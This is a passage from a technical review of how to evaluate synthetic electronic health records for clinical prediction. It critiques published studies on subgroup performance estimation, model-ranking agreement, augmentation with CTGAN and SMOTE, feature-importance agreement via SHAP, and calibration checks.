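*Synthetic Health Data Can Augment Community Research Efforts*, a study of COVID-19 outcomes in US veterans, provides some evidence for the first effect. Models trained on synthetic data had systematically higher scores than those trained on real data. The paper attributes this inflation to a loss of complexity and variability.

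The enhanced generator's success gives limited support to the smoothing explanation. One of its penalties, on maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), discourages any mismatch between real and synthetic records, whether or not smoothing caused it. The other makes the model's output change little when its input changes slightly, which is not an obvious remedy for data that are already too smooth. A more direct test would compare real and synthetic data on the spread of values and the number of deaths among patients who looked stable.

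Chance also affects the TRTS gap more than the TSTR gap. Luck in the choice of test patients mostly cancels out in a TSTR test, but not in a TRTS test, where one model makes predictions for two different sets of patients. The real eICU patients in the TRTS comparison included about 2,800 who died. With an AUROC near 0.8, two real samples of that size would typically differ in AUROC by about 0.006, so chance is an unlikely explanation for TimeDiff's gap of 0.019. In MIMIC-III, with about 1,400 deaths, the typical difference would be about 0.008, which is more than the enhanced generator's gap of 0.006.

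The gap might not stay this small for new patients. The real patients in the TRTS comparison were the ones the generator had trained on, so a generator that copied them would have had almost no gap. Ibrahim and colleagues tried nine combinations of penalty weights and tuned them separately for each database and task. If they chose the weights using the same gaps they reported, some of the improvement is luck. A stricter test would fix the weights first and then use real patients whose records were not used to train either the generator or the downstream model.

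### Synthetic patients for small subgroups

A hospital may want to know how well a model works for a group such as Asian women over 70, but have too few of these patients to measure it reliably. A generator can produce thousands of synthetic ones. Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether a synthetic cohort gives a better estimate of the model's AUROC than a small real sample does.

They defined 32 subgroups from four age bands, two sexes and four ethnic categories. For each subgroup, they took the model's AUROC on 80% of the real patients as the true value. They compared two estimates with it, one from the remaining 20% of real patients and one from a synthetic cohort as large as the 80%. They repeated the random split five times.

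| Database and task | Average error, small real set | Average error, enhanced generator | Subgroups where synthetic was closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| eICU, death | 0.075 | 0.050 | 76% |
| eICU, length of stay | 0.044 | 0.028 | 72% |
| MIMIC-III, death | 0.142 | 0.081 | 84% |
| MIMIC-III, length of stay | 0.067 | 0.042 | 76% |

The average error fell by 33% to 43%, somewhat less than the "up to 50%" in the paper's abstract. The percentages in the last column are all multiples of 4%, which fits 25 subgroups but not 32. The other seven may have been too small to score, and a hospital would most need help with subgroups that small.

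The design also favours the synthetic cohort, because all the real patients in this comparison came from the generator's training set. Suppose that, by chance, several of the reference patients in one subgroup died with normal vital signs. The model's AUROC on the reference patients in that subgroup will be low. The generator was trained on these patients and may reproduce the same pattern, while the small real set contains different patients with their own chance patterns. Even a generator that only copied training patients at random would draw about 80% of each cohort from the reference patients. It would look like an excellent source of test patients without having learned anything general about the subgroup.

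The comparison with a fifth of the real patients matches only some situations. A hospital that trains its own generator can test on all its real patients, five times as many as the comparison uses. The comparison is more relevant to a small hospital that has a few test patients and receives synthetic ones from a larger hospital, but then the true value should come from the small hospital's population.

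van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023), in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, used a fairer design. They trained the generator only on the small real test set and took the true value from a separate, much larger set of real data. They worked with five medical and financial datasets, none of them time series. For subgroups defined by two features, such as young women, the average error in estimated performance was 11.9 with synthetic data and 20.3 with the small real test set.

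A generator can improve on the data it learned from by borrowing information across groups. If low blood pressure raises the risk of death by a similar amount in most patients, the generator can learn this from everyone and apply it to a subgroup with only 20 members, which gives a less noisy estimate than those 20 alone would. But if the relationship between low blood pressure and death is different in that subgroup, borrowing hides the difference, which may be what the hospital wanted to find.

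Van Breugel and colleagues estimate uncertainty by training several generators from different random starts and measuring how much their results vary. With five or ten generators, the resulting intervals contained the true value more often than bootstrap intervals from the real test set did. The researchers warn that synthetic data may still fail when a group has only a handful of real members. Generators that all make the same mistake would also give similar results, so a narrow interval doesn't prove that an estimate is accurate.

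### Putting models in the right order

Some users of synthetic data need to know only which of several models is best. A hospital might have outside teams compete to develop models on synthetic patients, then retrain the winning design on its real ones. The exact scores on synthetic data matter little as long as they rank the models correctly.

Jordon, Yoon and van der Schaar (2018), in *Measuring the quality of Synthetic data for use in competitions*, proposed a test for this use. The tester trains and tests each candidate model on real data, then trains and tests it again on synthetic data. The synthetic ranking agreement (SRA) is the share of pairs that come out in the same order both times:

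SRA = pairs of models in the same order on both datasets / all pairs of models

With 12 models there are 66 pairs. If 60 are in the same order, the SRA is 0.91. A random order would give 0.5 on average. Jordon and colleagues count all pairs, rather than only checking whether the best model is the same, because developers improve a model through many small comparisons and could make the wrong choice in any of them.

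The result depends on which models the tester includes. Jordon and colleagues warn against including many variants of one method, such as neural networks with two and three layers, because if a generator's data misranked that method, many pairs of models would be in the wrong order at once. They used 12 algorithms, ranging from logistic regression to boosted trees.

A dataset can rank models correctly even after losing much of its predictive signal. Jordon and colleagues demonstrated this on data from patients with heart failure by randomly flipping a growing share of the outcome labels. More flipped labels make the outcome harder to learn, so TSTR scores should fall. The SRA did not fall steadily, and it did not fall when the share of flipped labels rose from 10% to 15%.

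The mathematics of label flipping helps to explain this. If a fraction *p* of labels is flipped, a patient's apparent risk becomes

*p* + (1 − 2*p*) × true risk

In the earlier lactate example, patients with high lactate had a 30% risk of death and the others 5%. Flipping 10% of the labels changes these risks to 34% and 14%. High lactate still means a higher risk, so a model that uses lactate well should beat one that ignores it. But the risk for the low-lactate group is now nearly three times the original. *Utility Theory of Synthetic Data Generation* (2023) similarly shows in theory that synthetic data can rank models correctly even when their distribution differs from the real one. Ranking agreement is therefore useful evidence that synthetic data are suitable for a competition, but not that they are suitable for training a risk model.

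Results from intensive care are encouraging. *EHR-Safe* trained four types of model to predict death, first on real patients and then on synthetic ones. Boosted trees were best on MIMIC-III both times, with AUROCs of 0.762 after training on real patients and 0.736 after training on synthetic ones. Random forests were best on eICU both times, at 0.954 and 0.945.

The order was less stable further down the ranking. On MIMIC-III, a recurrent neural network had a slightly higher AUROC than the random forest after training on real data (0.728 against 0.723), but a much lower one after training on synthetic data (0.667 against 0.710). Someone using the synthetic results to choose between the two would wrongly pick the random forest, but would lose only 0.005 in AUROC on real data.

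Many studies summarise agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, as *Reimagining Synthetic Tabular Data Generation through Data-Centric AI* (2023) does. Like the SRA, this counts a swap between two nearly equal models as much as a swap between a good model and a useless one. *Benchmarking the Fidelity and Utility of Synthetic Relational Data* (2024) warns that the problem gets worse as the number of models grows, because more of them are almost tied. A more practical measure is how much performance on real data a user loses by choosing the model that scores best on synthetic data. In the EHR-Safe comparison, that loss was zero on both databases.

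Researchers can also use synthetic data to rank models for a population that differs from the original one. Van Breugel and colleagues trained seven types of model and a generator on data from US cancer patients. They then used the generator to produce synthetic patients whose basic characteristics, such as age, matched those of UK patients. Testing on these synthetic patients gave the same ranking of models as testing on real UK patients, while testing on the US test set did not. The average error in estimated accuracy was 0.023 with the synthetic patients and 0.258 with the US test set.

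### What an augmentation test needs

An augmentation test checks whether adding synthetic patients to a real training set improves predictions for other real patients. The review *Applications of generative artificial intelligence in outcome prediction in intensive care medicine* notes that the usual aim in intensive care is to supply more cases of a rare outcome. A fair test compares this approach with at least two alternatives.

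When synthetic patients are added to real data, one baseline is the same model trained on the real patients alone. The generator should learn only from those patients. EHR-M-GAN's gains, for example, are hard to interpret because its generator was trained on many more real patients than the baseline model was.

The other is simple oversampling. The most common method, SMOTE, takes a patient with the rare outcome, finds a similar patient with the same outcome, and creates a synthetic one at a random point between them. It runs in seconds and needs no neural network. There is little reason to use a complex generator that does no better than SMOTE.

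The tester must create all synthetic patients after splitting the data, using only training patients. If a SMOTE patient lies halfway between a training patient and a test patient, information about the test patient has entered the training set. The number of synthetic patients to add is also a setting, so the tester should use validation patients to choose it.

### A pilot on fluid overload

Rafiei, Ghiasi Rad and colleagues (2023), in *Improving irregular temporal modeling by integrating synthetic data*, included both alternatives. They wanted to predict which intensive-care patients would have fluid overload on their third day, defined as retaining fluid equal to at least 10% of their body weight. Only 10.8% of the real patients did. They used CTGAN, a GAN for tables, to generate a dataset as large as the original in which 44% of patients had fluid overload.

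They compared several models, including a "meta-model" that combined the predictions of three others. These are its results:

| Training data | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| With SMOTE | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| With SMOTE and CTGAN | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.54 |

Adding CTGAN's patients raised AUROC by 0.02, no more than the reported uncertainty of 0.02 to 0.03 on each score, while sensitivity, the share of patients with fluid overload whom the model flags, fell by half. Both sensitivity and positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have fluid overload, depend on the risk at which the model raises an alarm, so the fall may mean only that the model raised fewer alarms. The effect also varied between models. The AUROC of a logistic regression using all the variables fell from 0.80 to 0.77 with SMOTE, and was also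 0.77 with CTGAN's patients added.

Rafiei and colleagues did not train any model on real and CTGAN patients without SMOTE, so the results don't show what CTGAN contributes alone. They also probably created the synthetic patients before dividing the data for training and testing, in which case some synthetic patients were partly based on test patients. The methods section of *Machine learning vs. traditional regression analysis for fluid overload prediction* (Sikora, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset of 991 patients from the same source. If 10.8% of these had fluid overload, 107 had it and 884 did not, so balancing the whole dataset would take 777 more patients, exactly the number that Rafiei and colleagues created with SMOTE. Balancing only the four fifths used for training in each round would take about 620.

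### Separate models for under-represented groups

Prediction models often perform worse for ethnic groups with few patients in the training data. Perets and Rappoport (2023), in *Supopulation-Specific Synthetic EHR for Better Mortality Prediction*, trained a separate CTGAN for each such group and added the synthetic patients to the group's real ones. They then trained a separate mortality model for each group. The data came from MIMIC and covered 4,559 patients with sepsis and 11,062 with heart failure.

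| Patients | SMOTE | Real patients of the group only | Real and synthetic patients of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, Black | 0.796 | 0.805 | 0.834 |
| Sepsis, Asian | 0.767 | 0.751 | 0.903 |
| Sepsis, Hispanic | 0.642 | 0.556 | 0.695 |
| Heart failure, Black | 0.682 | 0.739 | 0.774 |
| Heart failure, Asian | 0.579 | 0.673 | 0.721 |
| Heart failure, Hispanic | 0.556 | 0.622 | 0.732 |

CTGAN has the highest AUROC in all six groups, but the way Perets and Rappoport chose its scores nearly guaranteed that it would beat the real-only model. They tried adding synthetic patients in amounts from 0% to 1,000% of the number of real ones and reported the best result for each group. They don't describe using separate validation patients to choose the amount. Because adding none was one of the options, the best result could hardly be worse than the real-only score, even if the synthetic patients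 were useless.

The test groups were also smaller than they appear. The paper lists 143 Asian patients in the sepsis test set, but its test groups add up to 4,559, the size of the whole cohort. Since only 35% of patients were set aside for testing, the test set probably included about 50 Asian patients. If ten of them died, an AUROC would be uncertain by about 0.17 either way, so picking the best of several scores could produce a large apparent gain.

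The comparison omits an important baseline, a single model trained on the real patients of every group. A model for Asian patients with sepsis had only about 93 real patients to train on, while the full training set had nearly 3,000. Many warning signs are the same in every ethnic group, so the combined model, even without synthetic data, might well predict better than the small one. Perets and Rappoport show that synthetic patients may help a model trained on very few real ones, but a hospital would seldom need to build such a model.

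### Moving a model to another hospital

The strictest of these augmentation tests comes from cancer care. In *Evaluation of the Applicability of Synthetic Data*, Jang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) used a public synthetic dataset based on colorectal cancer patients at three Korean institutions. They tested it on real patients from a fourth hospital, whose records were not used to train the generator. The task was to predict survival seven years after diagnosis from 12 variables found in both datasets.

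They had 30,683 synthetic patients and 2,170 real ones. Of the real patients, 1,386 were for training, 409 for choosing settings and 375 for the final test. The main comparison was between three kinds of model:

- The hospital-only model trained on the real patients.
- The synthetic-only model trained on the synthetic patients and then made predictions for the hospital's patients without any adjustment.
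- The fine-tuned model trained on the synthetic patients first, then added further decision trees fitted to the hospital's patients.

Jang and colleagues built each kind of model in 12 settings, which combined two algorithms, three ways of handling the imbalance between deaths and survivors, and two tuning goals. The synthetic-only model had a lower AUPRC than the hospital-only model in 10 settings, and the difference was statistically significant in three of them. It had a higher AUPRC in the other two, but neither difference was statistically significant.

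The fine-tuned model did better than the hospital-only model in eight settings, and the difference was significant in four. All four used random undersampling, which discards survivors until they no longer outnumber the patients who died. About a fifth of the hospital's patients died, so undersampling would have left roughly 550 of the 1,386 training patients. The hospital-only model was weakest in these settings, with an AUPRC of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with 0.40 to 0.47 in the others. Synthetic patients may have helped mainly by replacing real patients that undersampling had removed. In the eight settings without undersampling, fine-tuning changed AUPRC by −0.03 to +0.03, and none of the changes was significant.

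However, the best fine-tuned model reached an AUPRC of 0.54, while the best hospital-only model in any setting reached 0.47, so the synthetic patients may have added something more. Both figures are the best of 12 results on the same 375 patients, so the comparison would need to be repeated on new patients.

The two datasets differed in ways that could easily explain the poor synthetic-only results. Cancer had grown into the nerves, a known sign of a poor outcome, in 0.7% of synthetic patients and 29.4% of the hospital's patients. The death rate was 6.3% in the synthetic data and 19.9% at the hospital. Some of these differences may come from the generator and others from the hospitals' patients or record-keeping. To tell which, Jang and colleagues would have needed a model trained on the real patients of the three original institutions. If that model had also performed poorly at the fourth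 hospital, the generator would not be the main cause.

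## Comparing which features the models rely on

A lower AUROC or AUPRC can show that a model trained on synthetic records has learned something badly, but not what it has learned badly. The score may also not fall, because the model can often use another feature in place of the one the generator distorted.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 patients at one hospital have both high lactate and low blood pressure, and the other 800 have neither. Of the 200, 30% die, compared with 5% of the rest. A model trained on real records relies on lactate, while a model trained on synthetic records relies on blood pressure. Both have an AUROC of 0.72, so the TSTR gap is zero. At a second hospital, staff start vasopressors earlier, and half of the patients with high lactate have normal blood pressure but the same risk of death as before. The lactate model still has an AUROC of 0.72, but the blood-pressure model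 drops to 0.61.

*FedEHR-Gen* lists ways in which hospitals often differ, such as patient populations, clinical workflows, coding practices and how often staff take measurements. Similar differences can arise within one hospital when treatment guidelines change.

*Modeling of longitudinal immune profiles reveals distinct immunogenic signatures*, a study of COVID-19 vaccination in people living with HIV, compared a random forest trained on real data with one trained on synthetic data. On the same real patients, their AUROCs were 0.996 and 0.991, respectively, but the correlation between their feature rankings was only 0.74. Several different sets of features may be enough to solve a task this easy.

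### Measuring importance

The comparison takes four steps:

1. Train one model on real patients and an identical one on as many synthetic patients.
2. Compute how important each feature is to each model, using the same real test patients for both.
3. Measure how well the two lists of importance values agree.
4. Do the same for two models trained on separate samples of real patients, which gives the noise floor.

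Permutation importance is the simpler way to do step 2. The tester shuffles one feature among the test patients, so that each patient gets someone else's value, and records how much the model's score falls. If shuffling lactate many times lowers the AUROC from 0.85 to an average of 0.81, the importance of lactate is 0.04.

SHAP values divide up a single prediction. For one patient, the SHAP value of feature *j* is

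φ(*j*) = average over all orders of [*v*(*S* and *j*) − *v*(*S*)]

where *S* is the set of features that come before *j* in a given order. The term *v*(*S*) is the model's average prediction when the features in *S* have this patient's values and the rest have values from other patients.

Suppose a model's average predicted risk is 10%. For one patient, the prediction averages 25% with only the patient's lactate filled in, 15% with only the blood pressure, and 40% with both. Lactate adds 15 percentage points if it is filled in before blood pressure and 25 if it is filled in after, so its SHAP value is the average, 20 points. Blood pressure adds 5 or 15, for a SHAP value of 10. The two values add up to 30 points, the difference between this patient's predicted risk and the average. To get a feature's overall importance, the tester averages its absolute SHAP values over all patients.

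Both models need to be tested on the same patients because a feature's importance depends on the patients as well as the model. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between the patient's value and the average. If synthetic lactate values vary half as much as real ones, lactate will look half as important on synthetic patients, even if its coefficient is correct.

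It helps to compute both SHAP values and permutation importance, because only permutation importance uses the patients' outcomes. If a generator creates a false link between type of insurance and death, insurance will have large SHAP values in a model trained on the synthetic records. But shuffling insurance among real patients won't lower the model's AUROC, and may raise it. A feature with large SHAP values but no positive permutation importance is therefore worth checking.

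Importance values are also imperfect estimates. *Ψ-Resilience* (2026) compares several methods on artificial data where the true importance of each feature is known. In two of the settings where SHAP did best, its rankings correlated with the true ranking at 0.82 and 0.81.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose a mortality model has five features, with these average SHAP values in percentage points:

| Feature | Trained on real patients | Rank | Trained on synthetic patients | Rank |
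|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 6.0 | 1 | 2.0 | 3 |
| Age | 3.0 | 2 | 4.0 | 1 |
| Heart rate | 2.0 | 3 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Urine output | 1.5 | 4 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Temperature | 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 5 |

Spearman correlation compares the ranks. With *n* features and a difference *d* between each feature's two ranks, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / [*n*(*n*² − 1)]

Lactate moves by two places, and age and heart rate by one each, so the sum is 6 and the correlation is 1 − 36/120, or 0.70. Other measures give quite different impressions of the same two lists:

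| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | Ranks | 0.70 |
| Pearson correlation | Importance values | 0.39 |
| Kendall's tau | Share of feature pairs in the same order, minus the share in the opposite order | 0.60 |
| Top-two overlap | Features in both top twos | 1 of 2 |

Pearson correlation is low here because lactate lost two thirds of its importance, a drop that the ranks only partly reflect. The overlap shows the problem with the top features most directly, but it should be compared with chance. If a model has *p* features, two random lists of *k* features will share a fraction *k*/*p* of their entries on average. Here that is 40%, so sharing one of the top two features, or 50%, is hardly better than chance.

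Unimportant features can greatly change the correlations. If the model had 15 more features that neither version used, Pearson correlation would rise from 0.39 to 0.78 and Spearman correlation from 0.70 to 0.99, although the two versions would disagree about the five important features as much as before. In practice, unused features often have tiny importance values in random order, in which case Spearman correlation would average 0.57. A tester should therefore report the number of features and check the most important ones separately.

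The choice of *k* for the overlap is partly arbitrary. *Generating Synthetic Electronic Health Record Data Using Generative Adversarial Networks* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the top 20 features. An earlier benchmark, *A Multifaceted benchmarking of synthetic electronic health record generation models* (Yan, Yan and colleagues, 2022), set *k* by keeping the top features that retained 90% of the model's performance on real data. This gave 25 features for one hospital system and 20 for another.

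None of these measures shows whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction, because averaging the sizes of SHAP values discards their signs. A model in which high lactate lowered the predicted risk of death could still get a perfect score. The tester should therefore also check the signs, for example by plotting each feature's SHAP values against its measured values. *Balancing Privacy and Utility in Child and Adolescent Mental Health Services Research* compares such plots for models that predict how intensive a young person's care will be. The model trained on real data and the one trained on synthetic data both gave younger patients higher predictions.

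*Synthetic Survival Data Generation for Heart Failure Prognosis Using Deep Generative Models* (2025) uses a stricter rule. It fits a survival model to one feature at a time and counts the feature as preserved if its effect in the synthetic data is statistically significant and has the same sign as in the real data. The result depends on sample size, because even a weak effect becomes significant with enough synthetic patients. Some features also have effects that change sign across their range. If both low and high temperatures raise the risk of death, the tester has to check the two ends of the range separately.

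### Features that change a treatment's effect

Some researchers want to use synthetic records to estimate treatment effects, such as whether a vasopressor helps older patients more than younger ones. *Improving the Generation and Evaluation of Synthetic Data* (Amad, Qian and colleagues, 2025) proposes several metrics for this use. One measures how much treatment-effect estimates for each patient differ when the same models are trained on synthetic data instead of real data. The team tested it on four artificial datasets that differed only in how outcomes depended on the treatment and the patient's characteristics. Six standard fidelity scores were nearly the same for all four datasets, while the new metric ranked the datasets correctly.

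Amad and colleagues suggest an alternative for users who want to know which characteristics change a treatment's effect:

U_int = average over models of cos(*A*_real, *A*_synthetic)

Each *A* lists the features' average importance in a treatment-effect model. The cosine is similar to Pearson correlation but does not subtract each list's average first. A value of 1 means full agreement, 0 means no relation and −1 means opposite importance.

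Scores in the lower half of that scale are possible only if importance values can be negative. The average sizes of SHAP values are never negative, and using them gives the five-feature example a cosine of 0.82. Comparing the list of real importance values with the same list in reverse order still gives 0.37. Averaging signed values doesn't solve this, because a feature's positive and negative SHAP values largely cancel out across patients, leaving averages near zero. A score of 0.8 could therefore indicate much less agreement than it seems to, so the tester needs to compare it with the score between two real samples.

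They also suggest counting how often the two models agree on whether the treatment's effect is positive or negative. This matters most when the model will guide treatment, since getting the sign wrong could lead doctors to give a harmful drug.

### Importance by hour and by missing value

Each patient has 480 SHAP values, one for each of 20 variables at each of 24 hours. Averaging their absolute values across patients for each variable and hour shows when a variable influences the model's predictions. *TempShap* (2026), which explains forecasts of time series, summarises each variable's hourly averages by their centroid, the average time weighted by importance. If lactate has an importance of 1 at hour 6, 3 at hour 22 and 0 at all other hours, its centroid is hour 18.

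A shift in the centroid can reveal a fault in the generator. For example, a model trained on HALO's erratic body weights would tend to rely on weights from all the hours, because averaging many noisy values gives a better estimate than the last one alone. In real records, the latest weight is nearly enough by itself.

To measure the importance of a whole time series, the tester should add up each patient's hourly SHAP values before taking the absolute value. Suppose a model predicts death from the rise in lactate between the first and last hour. In a patient whose lactate is high but steady, the SHAP values for those two hours cancel out, and the total is correctly zero. Adding their absolute values instead would make lactate look important for this patient.

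Changing one hour at a time can also create unrealistic series. If the tester shuffles only the lactate value at hour 12, a patient's series might read 2, 9 and 2 mmol/L in consecutive hours, which real patients rarely show. According to *DynSHAP* (2026), standard SHAP estimates have the same problem because they replace values independently across time. Swapping a patient's whole series, or several consecutive hours, keeps more of the natural pattern.

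*DynSHAP* also includes a feature of random noise in its artificial test data, so any importance the feature receives must be an error. A tester can likewise add a column of random numbers to both the real and the synthetic training set. Features that rank below the random column are effectively unused, and the tester can leave them out of the correlations.

Flags for missing values need their own importance scores. Suppose that in the model trained on real records, the lactate result and the flag for whether staff measured lactate each have an importance of 3 points. In the model trained on synthetic records, the result has 6 and the flag has none. Lactate's total is 6 in both models, so a tester who reports only the total for each variable will miss that the synthetic records have lost the informative missingness.

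Relying on the flag can also be a weakness, because the flag is useless at a hospital that tests every patient's lactate on arrival. Reporting importance separately for flags helps show how much a model depends on local test-ordering habits.

### Five hospitals in eICU

*FedEHR-Gen* provides some of the few published results on feature importance for synthetic intensive-care time series. Each hospital trains the generator on its own patients' records and sends only the model's parameters to a central server, which combines them. The comparison used five eICU hospitals and two outcomes, acute respiratory failure (from four hours of data) and death in hospital (from 48 hours).

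The reference model was trained on the pooled real records of all five hospitals. The SHAP values of models trained only on synthetic records had a Pearson correlation of about 0.76 to 0.79 with those of the reference model, and these models had a lower AUPRC than models trained on real data. Hybrid training, which gave each hospital as many synthetic records as it had real ones, raised the correlation to about 0.85 for respiratory failure and 0.86 for death.

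The hybrid models had an AUPRC of about 0.17 for respiratory failure and 0.41 for death. When the synthetic records came from a generator with simpler parameter averaging, the hybrid models reached 0.15 and 0.34. In this study, the models that predicted better also had closer SHAP agreement.

The rise in agreement from below 0.80 to about 0.85 is weak evidence of the synthetic records' quality, because half of the hybrid training data was real and came from the same patients as the reference model's data. Agreement would probably have risen with poorer synthetic records too.

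The number of features also makes these correlations hard to interpret. The eICU data had 2,382 features per time window for predicting death and 5,854 for respiratory failure, most of them rare yes-or-no entries. If most of these features hardly affect either model, the models could disagree greatly about the few that do and still have a correlation of 0.78, as in the example with 15 unused features. *FedEHR-Gen* also doesn't specify whether it averages each feature's SHAP values over patients before computing the correlation.

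Some of the disagreement may come from the training method. The hybrid models had the highest SHAP agreement among the federated approaches, which keep records at each hospital. If the comparison included federated training on real records alone, even that gave a correlation below about 0.86, which makes the synthetic-only figures look less poor.

### When prediction and importance disagree

The generator whose records give the best predictions does not always best preserve feature importance. Yan, Yan and colleagues compared five GANs and a baseline that drew each feature separately from its real distribution. They used boosted trees for two prediction tasks. The first was to predict death within six months of the last visit, using records from 188,743 patients at the University of Washington. The second was to predict hospital admission within 21 days, using records from 20,499 outpatients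 with COVID-19 at Vanderbilt University Medical Center.

For the Washington patients, a generator called EMR-WGAN had the highest average TSTR score and the largest overlap in top features. For the Vanderbilt patients, EMR-WGAN again had the highest TSTR score, but the WGAN generator had the largest overlap. Someone choosing a generator for Vanderbilt's records by AUROC alone would not have picked WGAN, even though it best preserved the important predictors.

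The benchmark used three synthetic datasets per generator, which Yan, Yan and colleagues considered too few for significance tests in many cases. They had also chosen the three, out of five, that best matched the real frequencies of individual features. The difference at Vanderbilt may therefore be partly due to chance. The records were summaries of each patient's history rather than hourly measurements, so the result might not hold for intensive-care time series.

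### Agreement between real samples

Two models trained on real data can also disagree about which features matter. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows this with 50 boosted-tree models trained on breast cancer data, whose features describe cell nuclei. The largest perimeter and the largest area have a correlation of 0.98, and their order of importance differed in 48% of comparisons between models, close to the 50% expected by chance. The order of three other closely related pairs differed in 28% to 42% of comparisons.

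Intensive-care records contain many pairs of closely correlated features, such as systolic and mean arterial pressure, and a model can often use one in place of the other. If mean pressure ranks second and systolic pressure sixth when a model is trained on real records, and the two swap ranks when it is trained on synthetic records, the change may not reflect a flaw in the synthetic data.

*A novel pipeline for realistic synthetic longitudinal EHR data generation* reports an overall Spearman correlation of 0.73 between feature importance in models trained on real and synthetic MIMIC-III data. In the real-trained model, age ranked second and a flag for being over 60 was also in the top ten. After synthetic training, age fell to fifth, and flags for being over 70 and over 80 entered the top ten. Both models clearly relied on age, but likely through different columns.

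To avoid counting such changes as losses, the tester can group related features before comparing the models. With SHAP, the tester adds up each patient's SHAP values within a group, and with permutation importance, the tester shuffles all the features in a group together. The tester should define the groups before seeing the results. Lactate and blood pressure should stay separate even though they are related, because their relationship can change between hospitals.

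The clearest comparison with real-versus-real agreement comes from outside intensive care. In *High‐Fidelity Synthetic Data Replicates Clinical Prediction Performance in a Million‐Patient Diabetes Cohort*, Ortuño, de la Oliva Roque and colleagues (2026) used records from 908,673 adults with diabetes in Andalusia, Spain. They trained a generator on sequences of diagnoses and ages, then predicted which patients would develop chronic kidney disease. Their prediction model adds up a separate learned curve for each feature, which makes feature importance easy to compute.

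They measured agreement with a weighted version of Kendall's tau that penalises disagreements near the top of the list more heavily. In the five-feature example, one common weighting lowers tau from 0.60 to about 0.45, because both reversed pairs involve lactate, the most important feature.

| Comparison | Median weighted tau |
|---|---|
| Real-trained models with each other | Above 0.95 |
| Synthetic-trained models with each other | Above 0.95 |
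| Real-trained with synthetic-trained models | About 0.71 to 0.75 |

(A figure caption in the paper gives slightly different limits, above 0.9 for the first two rows and 0.71 to 0.76 for the last.)

Ortuño and colleagues call the agreement between real-trained and synthetic-trained models strong and conclude that the synthetic data preserve the model's clinical interpretation. The agreement looks weaker against their own reference values. Retraining on real patients hardly changed the feature ranking, while switching to synthetic patients changed it considerably. Five synthetic datasets gave similar results, so one unusual dataset can't explain the change. Switching to synthetic patients lowered the AUROC only from 0.73 to 0.70.

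However, the reference is somewhat too strict. The real-trained models came from ten repeats of ten-fold cross-validation. Each model trained on nine tenths of the same patients, so any two shared about 90% of their training data. Models trained on two separate samples would agree less, though with several hundred thousand patients in each sample, agreement probably wouldn't fall as low as 0.75.

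An agreement of 0.75 between synthetic and real data should be judged against the agreement between two real samples. If two real samples agree at 0.78, synthetic data that reach 0.75 have lost very little, but if the real samples agree at 0.97, the loss is large. Readers also cannot compare 0.75 on one measure with 0.75 on another. *An ELIXIR scoping review on domain-specific evaluation metrics for synthetic data* found that studies of synthetic health records often use different metrics, which makes their results hard to compare.

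Without a reference value, descriptions of agreement depend heavily on judgement. *Democratising Clinical AI through Dataset Condensation for Classical Clinical Models* (2026) tests small artificial datasets designed to replace large training sets, partly by comparing SHAP plots and hazard ratios between models trained on the artificial data and models trained on the original data. In the models trained on artificial data, haemoglobin and platelets were less important or disappeared from the plots, and other variables such as creatinine sometimes replaced them. The paper concludes that the two kinds of model are closely aligned, but these differences might matter to a hospital that needs a model to respond to falling platelets.

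### Right order, wrong size

Importance rankings can agree well even when the synthetic records have serious faults. Ortuño and colleagues also compared how often women and men receive new diagnoses at each age. They measured the distance between the real and synthetic curves with a method that tolerates shifts in time. This distance ranged from 0.25 to 0.64 across the five synthetic datasets, compared with about 0.01 between different real samples. The researchers considered the fluctuations in one dataset clinically implausible. Agreement on feature importance varied little across the five, so it was little help in identifying the worst datasets.

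Average importance can also hide differences in which features the models rely on for particular patients. One model might rely on lactate for surgical patients and blood pressure for medical ones, while another does the reverse. If the two groups are the same size, both features could have the same average importance in both models. Comparing the two models' SHAP values patient by patient would show the difference.

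Even perfect agreement between feature importances doesn't show that the effects are the right size. Suppose a generator weakens every relationship, so that a logistic regression trained on its records has coefficients exactly half as large as they should be. This halves each feature's importance on the log-odds scale but doesn't change the order or the signs. Spearman correlation, Pearson correlation and cosine similarity all still equal 1, and the AUROC doesn't change.

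The predicted risks can still be badly wrong. For a patient with average measurements, both models might predict log-odds of −2.5, a risk of about 8%. If a sicker patient's measurements should add 2 to the log-odds, the predicted risk should be 38%. With halved coefficients, they add only 1, so the model trained on synthetic records predicts 18%.

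## Checking risk estimates, rare outcomes and patient subgroups

A risk model is well calibrated if its predictions match how often the outcome occurs. Among patients with a predicted 10% risk of death, about 10 in 100 should die. A model that predicts 18% for patients whose real risk is 38% is badly calibrated, even if it ranks patients well by risk.

Calibration matters whenever a hospital acts on the size of a risk. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, compare two British models that predict the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. Their AUROCs are almost the same, at 0.771 and 0.776. But the second model overestimates risk, so at a 20% treatment threshold it selects 206 of every 1,000 men, compared with 110 for the first, which is well calibrated.

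### Slope and intercept

The usual check works with log-odds. For a risk *p*, the log-odds are ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)]. The tester takes the model's predictions for real test patients and fits a logistic regression with only two numbers:

log-odds of death = α + β × predicted log-odds

The calibration slope β should be 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are too close together. A model with coefficients half as large as they should be has a slope of 2.

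The calibration intercept measures whether predictions are too high or too low on average. The tester fixes β at 1 and fits only α, as *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* does. An intercept of 0 is ideal, and a negative one means the model overestimates risk. Some papers, such as *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization*, instead fit α and β together and report that α. The two values can differ greatly if the slope is far from 1, so a study should specify which one it uses.

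For a model trained on synthetic patients, the check has five steps:

1. Train an identical model on real patients, and use both models to predict risks for the same real test patients.
2. Compare each model's average predicted risk with the real death rate.
3. Estimate both slopes and intercepts, with bootstrap intervals.
4. If the test set is large enough, plot observed death rates against predicted risks.
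5. Repeat the check in subgroups chosen before seeing any results.

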